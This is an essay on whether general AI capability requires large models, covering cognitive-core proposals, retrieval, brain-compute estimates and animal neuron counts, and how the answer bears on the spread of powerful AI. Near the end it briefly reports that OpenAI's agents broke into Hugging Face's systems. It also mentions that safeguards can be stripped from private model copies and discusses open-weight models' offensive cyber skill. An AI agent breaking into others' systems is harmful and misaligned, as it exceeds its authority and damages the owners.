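This might help because an ordinary model uses several layers to work out, for example, that the tokens in "Diana, Princess of Wales" together refer to one person. With Engram, the model can look up much of that information instead.

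DeepSeek compared two 27-billion-parameter models with the same training data and compute per token. One had 5.7 billion of its parameters in the table instead of in experts. It scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, as one might expect from a better memory, but it also scored 5.0 points higher on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and 2.4 points higher in mathematics. The researchers think the table saves the early layers from reconstructing common phrases, which leaves more of the network free for reasoning.

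With the table switched off after training, the model kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, but 93% on a reading test where the passage contains the answer. Factual recall and reading comprehension were therefore largely separate. But the separation was incomplete, and the model without its table still had 21 billion parameters, so Engram doesn't show that a reasoning core could be small. The lowest error came from putting about a fifth to a quarter of the spare parameters in the table, and moving more of them there made the model worse.

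In 2025 Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues, many of them at ByteDance, trained two looped models, which reuse their layers. The models, called Ouro, have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and run each token through their layers four times. They matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters on many tests. To find out why, the researchers repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with small models. Looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter, so looping did not let them store more. But the looped models were better at combining the facts they had stored, for example in arithmetic with several steps.

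This suggests that a small model can gain reasoning ability without gaining knowledge. The gain requires more compute, since four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much compute per token as one pass through 10 billion.

### Looking facts up

The premise about replacement has been tested the longest. In 2021 Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind built RETRO, a model with 7.5 billion parameters and a database of 2 trillion tokens. RETRO divides its text into 64-token passages. For each passage, it finds similar ones in the database and uses them, along with the text that followed them, to predict what comes next. On a large collection of English text, it predicted about as well as GPT-3, which has about 25 times as many parameters.

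In 2023 Tobias Norlund and colleagues found that RETRO's advantage came mostly from passages that shared exact words with the text the model was predicting. Copying is useful when the answer is a name or a date, but this result gives little reason to think retrieval improves reasoning.

RETRO also learned facts in the usual way, because nothing stopped it from storing them. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models* (Linxi Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tried to prevent this. The researchers marked the facts in Wikipedia articles and moved them to a database. Where an article gave someone's birthplace, for instance, the training text now contained a database query followed by the answer. The model learned to write the query, but it wasn't penalised for failing to predict the answer, so training did little to make it memorise birthplaces. Models with fewer than 400 million parameters were competitive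 with much larger ones on tests of factual accuracy. Models this small can't do difficult reasoning, so the experiment supports replacing memorised facts with lookups, but not the whole proposal.

In 2025, Apple researchers led by Hadi Pouransari built a model with 160 million parameters and a separate bank of 4.6 billion more, from which it fetches 18 million relevant to the text it is processing. Training puts common knowledge in the model and rare knowledge in the bank. With the bank, the small model performed about as well as an ordinary model more than twice its size. This saves fast memory, but the whole system stores over ten times as many parameters as the ordinary model.

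Retrieval works best for obscure facts. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues tested models on 14,000 facts of varying popularity. On the obscure ones, small models with retrieval beat much larger models without it. On popular ones, retrieval sometimes made the answers worse, because the search returned a misleading passage and the model used it instead of the correct answer it had learned.

A core therefore has to judge when to look something up, and small models are often bad at this. Karpathy imagines a core that "knows that it doesn't know". In Li's tests, models gave a wrong answer to 37–47% of questions about founding years, where any plausible date will look right, compared with under 1% of questions about capitals. A developer could make the core search every time, but that would be slow, and the results would sometimes mislead it.

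### The compression-coverage hypothesis

Weibo's researchers offer a more general account of which abilities fit in a small model. After their 3-billion-parameter model did well at competition mathematics, they proposed the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis in *VibeThinker-3B*. It distinguishes two kinds of ability:

- Parameter-dense abilities, such as solving mathematics problems, consist of a few procedures that a model can use again and again. These include searching for a solution, checking constraints and correcting errors. They compress well.
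- Parameter-expansive abilities, such as general knowledge and open-ended conversation, require coverage of a huge number of separate facts, concepts and unusual situations. They need many parameters.

Karpathy's proposal puts problem-solving in general into the core, whereas the hypothesis includes only problems with clear goals and reliable checks. According to the hypothesis, general-purpose competence needs many parameters. If that is right, a system could have an excellent reasoning core and still not be generally capable, even with a search engine.

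The report's main evidence is that VibeThinker-3B trails large models by more on GPQA-Diamond than on mathematics. But GPQA-Diamond can't be mainly a test of stored knowledge if scores on it rose by 24 points a year while stored knowledge stayed flat, as Li found. A fairer trial would let VibeThinker-3B search while answering the same questions, though it would first need training to use tools. If the gap closed, missing facts would be the likely cause. If it remained, the model would probably be missing skills or concepts that it can't look up.

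### Whether reasoning depends on knowledge

The software engineer Sean Goedecke likes the idea of a core but doubts it will work. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, he points out that people learn a technique from concrete examples and need a lot of practice before they can apply it generally. The examples might be "load-bearing", meaning that removing them would also remove the technique.

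A model can also need examples while it learns a skill but not afterwards. The small network that learned modular addition memorised examples at first and later stopped relying on them. Merullo's deletions suggest the same is true of logic, but his arithmetic results support Goedecke. Some skills may continue to depend on examples while others don't. A lawyer's sense of which precedent fits a case, for example, may consist largely of remembered cases.

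Goedecke also worries that reasoning may need broad concepts that small models lack. He cites research by Anthropic in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a larger one also had recognisable patterns for "animal" and "pet". These models had ordinary training, in which concepts compete with trivia for room, so removing the trivia might free enough room for the concepts. However, Mistral's smaller models lost more than facts, as their scores on questions about images showed.

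In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects that intelligence without knowledge leads to poor judgement. He thinks a version of himself that was equally clever but knew far less would "effectively be kind of dumb", and he gives young people as an example. He predicts that the cognitive core hypothesis is wrong and that a billion parameters are too few for anything beyond simple tasks on a phone.

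He also rejects the claim that knowledge gets in the way. He has seen models stick to standard methods too, but he blames their inability to change course when someone corrects them. Engram fits his view fairly well, since giving a model a better memory for common phrases improved its reasoning. It also fits Karpathy's view that weights do too much memory work. It doesn't support the stronger idea that a model would think better if it had less knowledge available.

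Mowshowitz's example of young people is persuasive because judgement involves knowing what usually matters, which a search engine can't easily supply. A new manager can look up employment law but may not realise that a casual remark has created a legal problem. Similarly, someone who wants to schedule exams without clashes may be facing a problem that mathematicians have studied for a century as the colouring of maps and graphs. If they have never heard of graph colouring, they won't search for it, and a program that looks for similar wording may not find it either.

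Karpathy accepts part of this. He told Patel that a core needs a "basic curriculum" of knowledge, because a model that had to look everything up couldn't think in its head. A curriculum of 10 million facts, at 50 bits each, would take 500 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that is a quarter of his billion-parameter core, and at 1 bit per parameter it is half. A curriculum of 100 million facts would not fit at either rate. Both fact counts are illustrative, since nobody knows how many facts good judgement requires, or whether it consists of separate facts.

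Goedecke also suggests that people may always prefer larger models because they will always be smarter. He observed in 2025 that small models had overtaken GPT-3.5 but were still mostly toys, because much better models were available online. This is a good reason to doubt that cores will dominate the market, but it doesn't affect whether a core could be generally capable.

### Whether a core with a store is a small system

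A core can have few parameters even when the system that contains it is large. Sizes in the table are based on four characters per token or six per word for text, and 16 bits per parameter. The last row is a hypothetical core with a copy of English Wikipedia, which had about 4.5 billion words in 2024.

| System | Parameters | Size of parameters | Size of text store |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 350 GB | none |
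| RETRO | 7.5 billion | 15 GB | about 8 TB |
| Core with English Wikipedia | 1 billion | 2 GB | about 27 GB |

RETRO has far fewer parameters than GPT-3, but its database takes up over 20 times as much space as GPT-3's parameters. The core and Wikipedia together, however, would fit easily on a laptop. Storing text is also cheap, because a model needs all its parameters in fast memory but can leave the text on an ordinary disk and read only a few passages at a time. Even Engram's table can sit in a computer's ordinary memory instead of on its AI chip. DeepSeek moved a 100-billion-parameter table there, and the model lost less than 3% of its speed.

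If Altman meant his trillion tokens of context literally, the model would have to hold them all in memory at once. At the 37 kilobytes per token that VibeThinker-3B needs, they would take 37 petabytes, about six million times the size of that model's parameters. To be practical, his tiny model would have to search the tokens instead, or use a much more compact kind of memory.

Looking things up also takes inference compute, because the model has to read what it finds. Goedecke says using a brief summary from a search takes "multiple orders of magnitude" less compute than using stored knowledge. By the usual rule of two operations per parameter per token, a 1-billion-parameter core that reads a 200-token summary and writes a 100-token answer uses 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Kimi K2 would use about 6.5 × 10¹² FLOP to write the same answer from memory, or 11 times as much. If the core has to read 10,000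 tokens of web pages first, it uses three times as much as Kimi K2. The compute saved therefore depends on how precisely the search finds the right passage.

Creating the core would also be a substantial project. Willison quotes a 2024 post in which Karpathy wrote that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. He concluded that models "have to first get larger before they can get smaller", because developers need larger models to help rewrite the data. In 2025 he still expected developers to distil the core from a much better model.

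A working core would therefore refute the claim that general capability needs many parameters, but not the claim that it needs a lot of stored knowledge or training compute. Like a tiny universal machine with a long tape, it would keep much of what makes it capable outside itself. The system is even harder to call small because it sends hard questions to the cloud. If a trillion-parameter model answers whatever the core can't, those parameters are part of the system, and a fair test of the core would have to disconnect it from that model.

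## What brains show about minimum size

The human brain is the only system everyone agrees is generally capable. It weighs about 1.5 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. General capability can't require more of any resource than a brain uses, so measuring the brain would put an upper limit on the minimum size of a general system.

An estimate of the brain's computing power would show how much is enough for general intelligence, but not the minimum. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, compares the problem to counting the bricks in the only bridge across a river. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but fewer might do. If the bridge is steel, we first have to work out how many bricks would do the same job.

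### How much computation a brain does

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, send each other electrical pulses, or spikes, across junctions called synapses. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, according to the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *In the Light of Evolution*, and roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and looked at four ways of estimating how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He puts most weight on a count of signals:

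10¹⁴–10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1–1 spikes per second × 1–100 FLOP per spike ≈ 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP per second

One operation per spike is enough for a simple model of the spike's effect on the receiving neuron, and 100 leaves room for complications. Working out when the neurons fire takes a similar amount of computation. Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits within the same range, and that the brain's other signals, many of them slower or less precise, add little. The table also gives his other estimates.

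| Basis of the estimate | FLOP per second |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Retina, from Moravec's estimate | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Retina, from neural-network models | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Visual cortex, from image classifiers | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Energy limit at 20 watts | about 7 × 10²¹ at most |
| Communication speed | 10¹⁴ or less in one estimate, 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ in another |

The retina and visual cortex figures start with the computation needed to partly imitate one part of the brain, and scale it up to the whole brain. For example, a standard image classifier needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second to recognise ten images a second, about as fast as a person can. For his middle estimate, Carlsmith assumes that a person uses 1% of the visual cortex for this task, and that a computer would need 100 times as much computation as the classifier to do it as well as a person. He calls these assumptions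 "very made-up".

The energy limit comes from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. Twenty watts is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. The limit isn't strict, because ordinary computers erase bits whenever they do arithmetic, but the brain may not work through operations that erase bits.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is probably enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. He finds the reasons for going below his main range more convincing than those for going above it. Yudkowsky goes much further and doubts that the brain's software is even 1% efficient, a claim that *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* disputes.

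By Carlsmith's figures, a single chip may already compute as fast as a brain. The H100 chips that Hugging Face used averaged about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, and their peak at 16 bits is about 10¹⁵. It would take at least 100 of them to match the top of Carlsmith's main range for the brain. An H100 can draw 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain.

Large language models use less computation to answer one person than the 10¹⁵ FLOP per second estimated for the brain. Kimi K2 uses about 3 × 10¹² FLOP per second to write 50 tokens a second, around a three-hundredth of the brain estimate. A 3-billion-parameter model at the same speed uses less than a three-thousandth. The brain is therefore not a counterexample to a claim that general capability takes, say, 100 times the inference compute of a small model, because the brain may use far more than that.

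### Why a synapse is not a parameter

A synapse is a little like a parameter, because experience changes its strength, which affects the signals that pass through it. If the two were equivalent, a human brain would have at least 36 times as many parameters as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. But a computer can use one parameter in many calculations, while a synapse only carries signals between the neurons it connects.

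Brains may need many synapses to hold what a computer could store once. Byrnes gives the example of edge detection in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. A vision program can learn to detect edges once and apply the same parameters to every part of an image. The visual cortex has hundreds of thousands of small patches, each handling a different part of the scene, and each probably has to learn about edges separately.

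Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores at most about 10 GB of information, or 0.001 bits per synapse. He assumed that about a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in a language model, estimated the size of that knowledge from such models, and multiplied by ten. He later raised the limit to 100 GB after a reader mentioned people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, 10 GB would fit in 40 billion parameters and 100 GB in 400 billion, so by this very rough measure a large language model could store at least as much information as a brain.

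The remaining synapses may still be useful for learning. Byrnes suggests a learner needs spare capacity to track many unlikely ideas until the evidence supports one. It could discard most of that capacity afterwards, as developers do when they distil a large model into a smaller one. If so, a brain's size may partly explain how children learn from so little language, and a smaller learner might need more data.

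### Crows and ravens

Some birds solve difficult problems with much smaller brains. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, found that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A macaw's brain is the size of a walnut and a macaque monkey's is the size of a lemon, but the macaw has more neurons in its forebrain, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term 'bird brain'* (2016). A brain's weight is therefore a poor measure of its computing capacity.

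Crows have far fewer neurons than apes. In *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022) counted more than 300 million neurons per side (over 600 million in total) in the crow's pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region, the Hallmark of the Human Brain* gives 6 to 7 billion neurons for a chimpanzee's cortex and 16 billion for a human's.

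Crows use tools, including to get other tools, and there is evidence that they reason about causes and plan ahead. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) gave eight hand-raised ravens nine physical and six social tasks, adapted from a set other researchers had used with apes. The ravens did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans in tasks involving quantities, causes, communication and learning from others, but had difficulty with some of the other tasks.

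These birds refute the claim that planning and causal reasoning need a large brain like an ape's. They are not generally capable, since nobody has taught a raven algebra or how to use a written language. Some parts of the test were also less demanding than their labels suggest. The "theory of mind" section, for example, included following someone's gaze, which Pika and colleagues say is only a precursor of understanding other minds.

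### Bees, half brains and small-brained hominins

A honeybee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to enter a maze, look at a colour and choose the branch marked with the same colour. The bees could also match patterns they had not seen in training, and bees that had learned the rule with smells could apply it to colours. The rule is surprisingly abstract for such a small brain, but most human tasks are much harder to learn.

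The AI researcher Paul Christiano points out that superhuman chess takes a computation much smaller than an insect's brain. Byrnes, who quotes him, finds this plausible because a superhuman chess network probably needs fewer than 50 million parameters. Christiano also thinks an intelligence no greater than a crow's could conceivably do science much better than people if it were designed for science. Such a system would be a strong counterexample to the claim that scale is necessary, but nobody has built one.

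Some people are generally capable with only half a cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain. Surgeons occasionally remove or disconnect the other half in childhood to stop severe epilepsy. In 2019 Dorit Kliemann and colleagues studied six high-functioning adults who had this operation as children. Many other patients have lasting intellectual disabilities, which may come from the original disease as well as the surgery, but the best outcomes show that general intelligence doesn't require both halves.

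This lowers the upper limit less than it seems. Half the cortex has about 8 billion neurons, or 9% of the brain's total, because most human neurons are in the cerebellum, a smaller structure at the back of the brain. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman born without a cerebellum. She could walk and speak, though with some difficulty. A person with a normal cerebrum and no cerebellum would have about a fifth of the usual number of neurons. Her case suggests that many of the cerebellum's neurons are unnecessary for language, but it can't show how much they contribute to other kinds of thinking.

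Extinct relatives of modern humans provide a less certain comparison. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until at least 60,000 years ago, had a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres, close to the size of a chimpanzee's. At the human density of neurons, it would have held about 25 billion. Archaeologists found stone tools in the same cave as the bones. *Homo naledi* in southern Africa had a slightly larger brain, and its discoverers claim that it buried its dead, but many other researchers find the evidence unconvincing. Toolmaking shows skill and probably some ability to learn from others, but not that either species had language or could have learned most of what people can.

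### People as large primates

If people are much more capable than chimpanzees because they have more neurons, then scale matters a great deal, at least for brains like ours. Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts make that explanation plausible. In rodents, a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large, because the neurons are also bigger. In primates, it is only 10 or 11 times as large. A rodent brain weighing 1.5 kilograms would have about 12 billion neurons, a seventh of the human number.

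The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, and each neuron uses about as much energy as one in other species. At 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, its 86 billion neurons use 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts. Herculano-Houzel estimates that chimpanzees have 28 billion neurons and gorillas 33 billion. She concludes that the human advantage may come simply from having more neurons, and suggests that cooking let humans get enough energy to run them.

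On this account, evolution enlarged the general primate brain design, which became generally capable somewhere between 6 and 16 billion cortical neurons. This would be a good example of scale producing general ability. But people also have language and a long childhood, so comparing them with chimpanzees can't isolate the effect of neuron number.

The link between neurons and intelligence has also needed some revision. In her 2013 chapter, Herculano-Houzel predicted that people have more neurons than any other animal. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* points out that elephants turned out to have about three times as many. Nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, with only about 5.6 billion in the cortex. This fits a revised version of the theory in which only cortical neurons count. In Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, Herculano-Houzel recalls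 that she had already predicted a low number for the elephant cortex, possibly 3 billion.

*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* estimates that a minke whale has about a third as many cortical neurons as a gorilla, and predicts that the whale's intelligence falls between that of monkeys and great apes. But a 2014 study counted 37 billion cortical neurons in long-finned pilot whales, more than twice the human number. If that count is correct, either the revised theory fails too or pilot whales are much more intelligent than anyone has shown.

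Other critics accept that neuron number matters but think it predicts behaviour poorly. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* argues that the correlation is too noisy to support conclusions about distantly related animals with different kinds of brain. The ravens, for example, matched chimpanzees on many tasks with several times fewer neurons. Even a tight correlation would apply only to evolved brains, and a machine need not have a brain's slow and noisy components.

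### The length of the genome

A brain's wiring is enormous, but it grows from a much smaller set of instructions. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits to store, and the whole genome fits in about 775 MB. The weights of the language model Kimi K2 Thinking take up over 750 times as much space.

The human brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, more than 16,000 for every bit in the genome, so the genome can't set them one by one. It has to specify general rules for growth and learning, and experience has to supply much of the rest. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues from this that the brain's learning algorithm must be fairly simple. He adds that the cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Like Sutskever, he points out that people are good at things their ancestors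 never evolved to do.

The argument is good evidence that a general system doesn't have to start with a huge amount of built-in knowledge. But it isn't evidence about how large the system becomes after learning, because a short genome produces a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, much as a short training program can produce a huge network.

"Simple" is also relative, since the genome's 775 MB would make a program of about 19 million lines at 40 bytes a line. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, so the relevant part is probably far shorter, but nobody knows by how much. The genome also isn't quite a complete set of instructions, because it depends on a living cell to read it and a body in which the brain can grow.

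### Byrnes's case for modest hardware

Byrnes thinks that something like one gaming graphics card could not only run a human-level system at human speed but also train it from scratch. He is describing a new method that resembles the brain, since he expects language models never to get there. His argument has five main premises:

1. The brain uses a fairly simple learning algorithm that researchers have not yet discovered.
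2. They will eventually understand it well enough to write it directly for computer chips.
3. It will then need no more than about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.
4. The knowledge it has to store will fit on the same hardware.
5. Training it will not take vastly more computation than running it.

The existence of people is strong evidence for part of the first premise, that there is something to discover. The uniform cortex and the short genome are weaker evidence that it is simple. Like McCarthy, Byrnes thinks we lack understanding, not hardware. He admits that nobody knows how the cortex works, that dozens of theories contradict each other, and that simulations based on them are toys. The second premise is therefore a prediction about research, and it could go unfulfilled for a long time even if the other premises are true.

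A program that reproduced every neuron might use far more computation than one that ran the brain's algorithms directly. Byrnes compares this to emulating the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 MHz. An emulator designed to copy the console's behaviour perfectly struggled to run at full speed on a 3 GHz computer, although less exact emulators had played the same games on 25 MHz machines.

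For the third premise, Byrnes starts with Carlsmith's count of signals and uses the lower figures of 10¹⁴ synapses and one operation per spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He suspects that a program written directly for chips could need about a hundredth of that, but says he offers this factor without justification. The card he had in mind, Nvidia's RTX 4090, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second. Forecasters on the website Metaculus were much less optimistic in 2023, with a median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷.

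Memory is a bigger problem for the argument than Byrnes suggests. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, which would easily hold his original 10 GB of knowledge but not the 100 GB he later allowed for. The 100 GB is an upper limit, so the true amount might still fit. A system could also keep rarely used memories elsewhere in the computer, as people seem to leave most of theirs dormant until something reminds them.

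Byrnes bases the fifth premise on human development. Raising a baby to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. He cites an estimate that the corresponding ratio for language models could be several hundred million. He has no firm explanation for this difference.

Byrnes expects training to take perhaps a couple of weeks once researchers have made the algorithm efficient and split the work across processors. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 20 years of experience would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP. One RTX 4090 running at its peak would need 24 years, so finishing in two weeks would take about 600 cards. If the efficient version needs only a hundredth of the computation, six cards would be enough. Either setup would be tiny compared with the data centres that companies use now, but training on a single card depends on the factor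 that Byrnes doesn't justify.

Byrnes thinks that if his estimate is off by a factor of 1,000 or more, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss an important principle that makes the brain efficient and use much more computation instead. A small general system would then be possible, but the first general systems people built would be large.

### Evolution and culture

Counting only one lifetime of computation toward creating a mind leaves out evolution. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a person's first 20 years take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the training compute of GPT-3 and a fifth of Kimi K2's. In a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra used a lifetime of learning as one of several "anchors" for estimating the computation needed to train such a system. Another was all the computation that animals' nervous systems had performed since neurons first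 evolved, which she put at about 10⁴¹ FLOP, some 30 million billion times as much as Kimi K2's training.

Cotra's figure is better as a pessimistic estimate than as a minimum, because researchers can aim directly at intelligence and study brains that already work. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and most of its computation went into finding food and avoiding predators. If researchers had to repeat evolution's search, they would need far too much computation to find even a compact brain-like algorithm, just as Levin search needs too much to find any but the shortest programs.

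Byrnes thinks a small team could find the brain's important settings by trial and error. He rejects the idea that evolution gave the brain too much fine detail for engineers to reproduce. The genome's length supports him, because everything evolution encoded in it about building brains had to fit in 775 MB, but it doesn't show how many trials the team would need.

Culture is another source of ability outside the individual brain. Modern humans existed for more than 200,000 years before anyone farmed, so a human brain alone does not quickly produce agriculture. By one common estimate, about 117 billion people have ever lived. If they lived 30 years on average, their brains performed about 10³⁵ FLOP in total. Teachers and books now pass on some of the most useful results to anyone who can learn them.

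People may be especially good at this kind of learning. When researchers gave apes and children the original version of the ravens' test, children aged two and a half did no better than chimpanzees on physical tasks but beat them on social ones. So some of the extra human neurons may have helped mainly with learning from others. *From fossils to mind* treats the connection between large brains and culture as an open question. But culture can't explain everything. Byrnes gives the example of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without a grammatical language to copy.

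A person who relies on culture can still be generally capable, because the definition requires an ability to learn, not an ability to invent everything alone. A machine with a similar ability could learn from the same books without repeating the thinking that produced them. It would then depend on a large external store of knowledge, as Karpathy's reasoning core would.

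## What each claim implies for the spread of powerful AI

How far powerful AI could spread depends on how much it costs to create a generally capable system and how much it costs to run one. If both costs are high, a few companies and governments will own every such system. If running one is cheap, a single published or stolen copy could reach millions of people, however much it cost to create.

The table sets out four cases. Scale means the compute used to train a system, or the compute and parameter memory needed to run it. An amount counts as large if it requires a data centre.

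| Where scale is needed | Who could build a general system | Who could run one | Where a control could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and running | Large companies and governments | The same few, with everyone else as their customers | Chips, data centres, training runs and customer accounts |
| Training only | Large companies and governments at first, then anyone who can copy or distil their models | Anyone with a good computer | The first training run, the security of the weights, the decision to publish them and access to the model's answers |
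| Present methods only | Large companies and governments, until somebody finds a better method | Depends on the new method | As in the first two rows until the discovery, then mainly the secrecy of the method |
| Nowhere | Small groups and individuals | Anyone | What people do with AI, and the defences of likely targets |

A system could also take little compute to create but a lot to run, as Levin search does. Neural networks are unlikely to fit this pattern, because training one involves running it on all its training data.

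### If training and running both take scale

If scale is necessary, most people could use a general system only through the company that runs it. The company could refuse dangerous requests, keep records and switch the system off if something went wrong. Governments would need to supervise only a few organisations.

The same arrangement would give those organisations great power. They could raise prices, read what their customers type and cut off a critic or a competitor. A government that controlled the data centres could do the same to its citizens. How beneficial it is for AI to be easy to control therefore depends on who controls it.

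The barrier would also get lower over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how this happens. Money buys compute at a rate that depends on hardware, and compute produces performance at a rate that depends on algorithms. When either rate improves, there are two effects:

- The access effect: a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford to reach it.
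- The performance effect: a given budget buys better performance, so those who spend most can go beyond the old limit.

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Suppose some ability costs $1 billion to create today. If hardware improves 1.5-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold, which are Genewein's lower figures, the cost falls 4.5-fold a year. A company with $10 million could afford the ability after about three years, and a group with $10,000 after about seven and a half. But after three years, $1 billion would buy what $100 billion buys now, so the biggest spender would have moved on to something better.

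This calculation assumes that everyone benefits equally from improvements. Gundlach's group found that past improvements helped large training runs most, which would make the small group wait longer. Pilz and colleagues add that leading companies have raised their spending faster than others and keep more of their methods secret. Both widen the lead that the performance effect preserves. The lead shrinks when better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving the leaders almost nothing to gain.

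A company with last year's model may lose to a competitor with this year's, but a model that can help someone make a weapon remains dangerous even after better models appear. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect supervision of the biggest spenders to address the most severe risks only for a time. They want governments to use that time to prepare for many more people having access to the same abilities.

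### If only training takes scale

Someone who downloads a finished model pays nothing for its training, so one decision to publish, or one theft, would be enough to spread a general system, and nobody could undo the spread. Anyone with a private copy can remove the model's safeguards and run it where no one can monitor its use.

Open-weight models show how quickly existing abilities spread. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 159.4. All these scores are uncertain by several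 points.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in offensive computer security, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

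It isn't clear that the lag is still getting shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 analysis that puts the lag in computer security at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, a later version. Epoch's earlier estimate for general ability, from October 2025, was about three months. The tests and models differ, so these figures don't establish a trend.

When the best models are improving quickly, a lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps it had seen in two closed models that April. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in computer security at its release, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

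Someone who can download a model may still be unable to run it. Kimi K3's parameters take up 1.56 TB, which would fill the memory of about fifty top gaming cards at 32 GB each. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on one such card, which cost less than $2,500, matched the performance of the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch cautioned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests. A year later, Pesce's *AI Comes Home* estimated a six-month lag for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, assuming its published scores are reliable.

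If these lags continued up to general capability, restrictions on the leading closed models would delay wide access by a few months to about a year. But the lags depend on a handful of companies that spend heavily on training and then give the models away. If those companies stopped publishing their best models, or a law stopped them, the lags could become much longer without any change in the technology. Current policy does little about this. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the security risks of some closed models, but it reportedly doesn't yet cover open-weight ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

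Publishing weights also has benefits. A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own computers, without sending patients' or clients' data to the developer. AISI adds that users can adapt such a model to their own work, and that no company can change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Wide access also makes it harder for a few companies or a government to decide who may use AI and for what. Both these benefits and the harm a model could do would grow with its ability.

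People disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more in computer security. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that has stopped one attack can stop millions of others. A critic quoted by The Next Web replies that attackers adapt faster. A criminal gang can change its methods within a week, while a hospital can't. Both could be right, since well-staffed organisations such as Hugging Face can use a new model as quickly as an attacker can.

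### Whether small models could find the flaws that Mythos found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic limited access to it so that defenders could fix the flaws first. That policy works only as long as freely available models can't do the same.

The security company AISLE tested this within days. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (Fort) describes how the company gave eight cheaper models, most of them open-weight, the section of code that contained one of Anthropic's main examples. All eight recognised the flaw. The smallest has about 20 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion per token, so it would run on a home computer.

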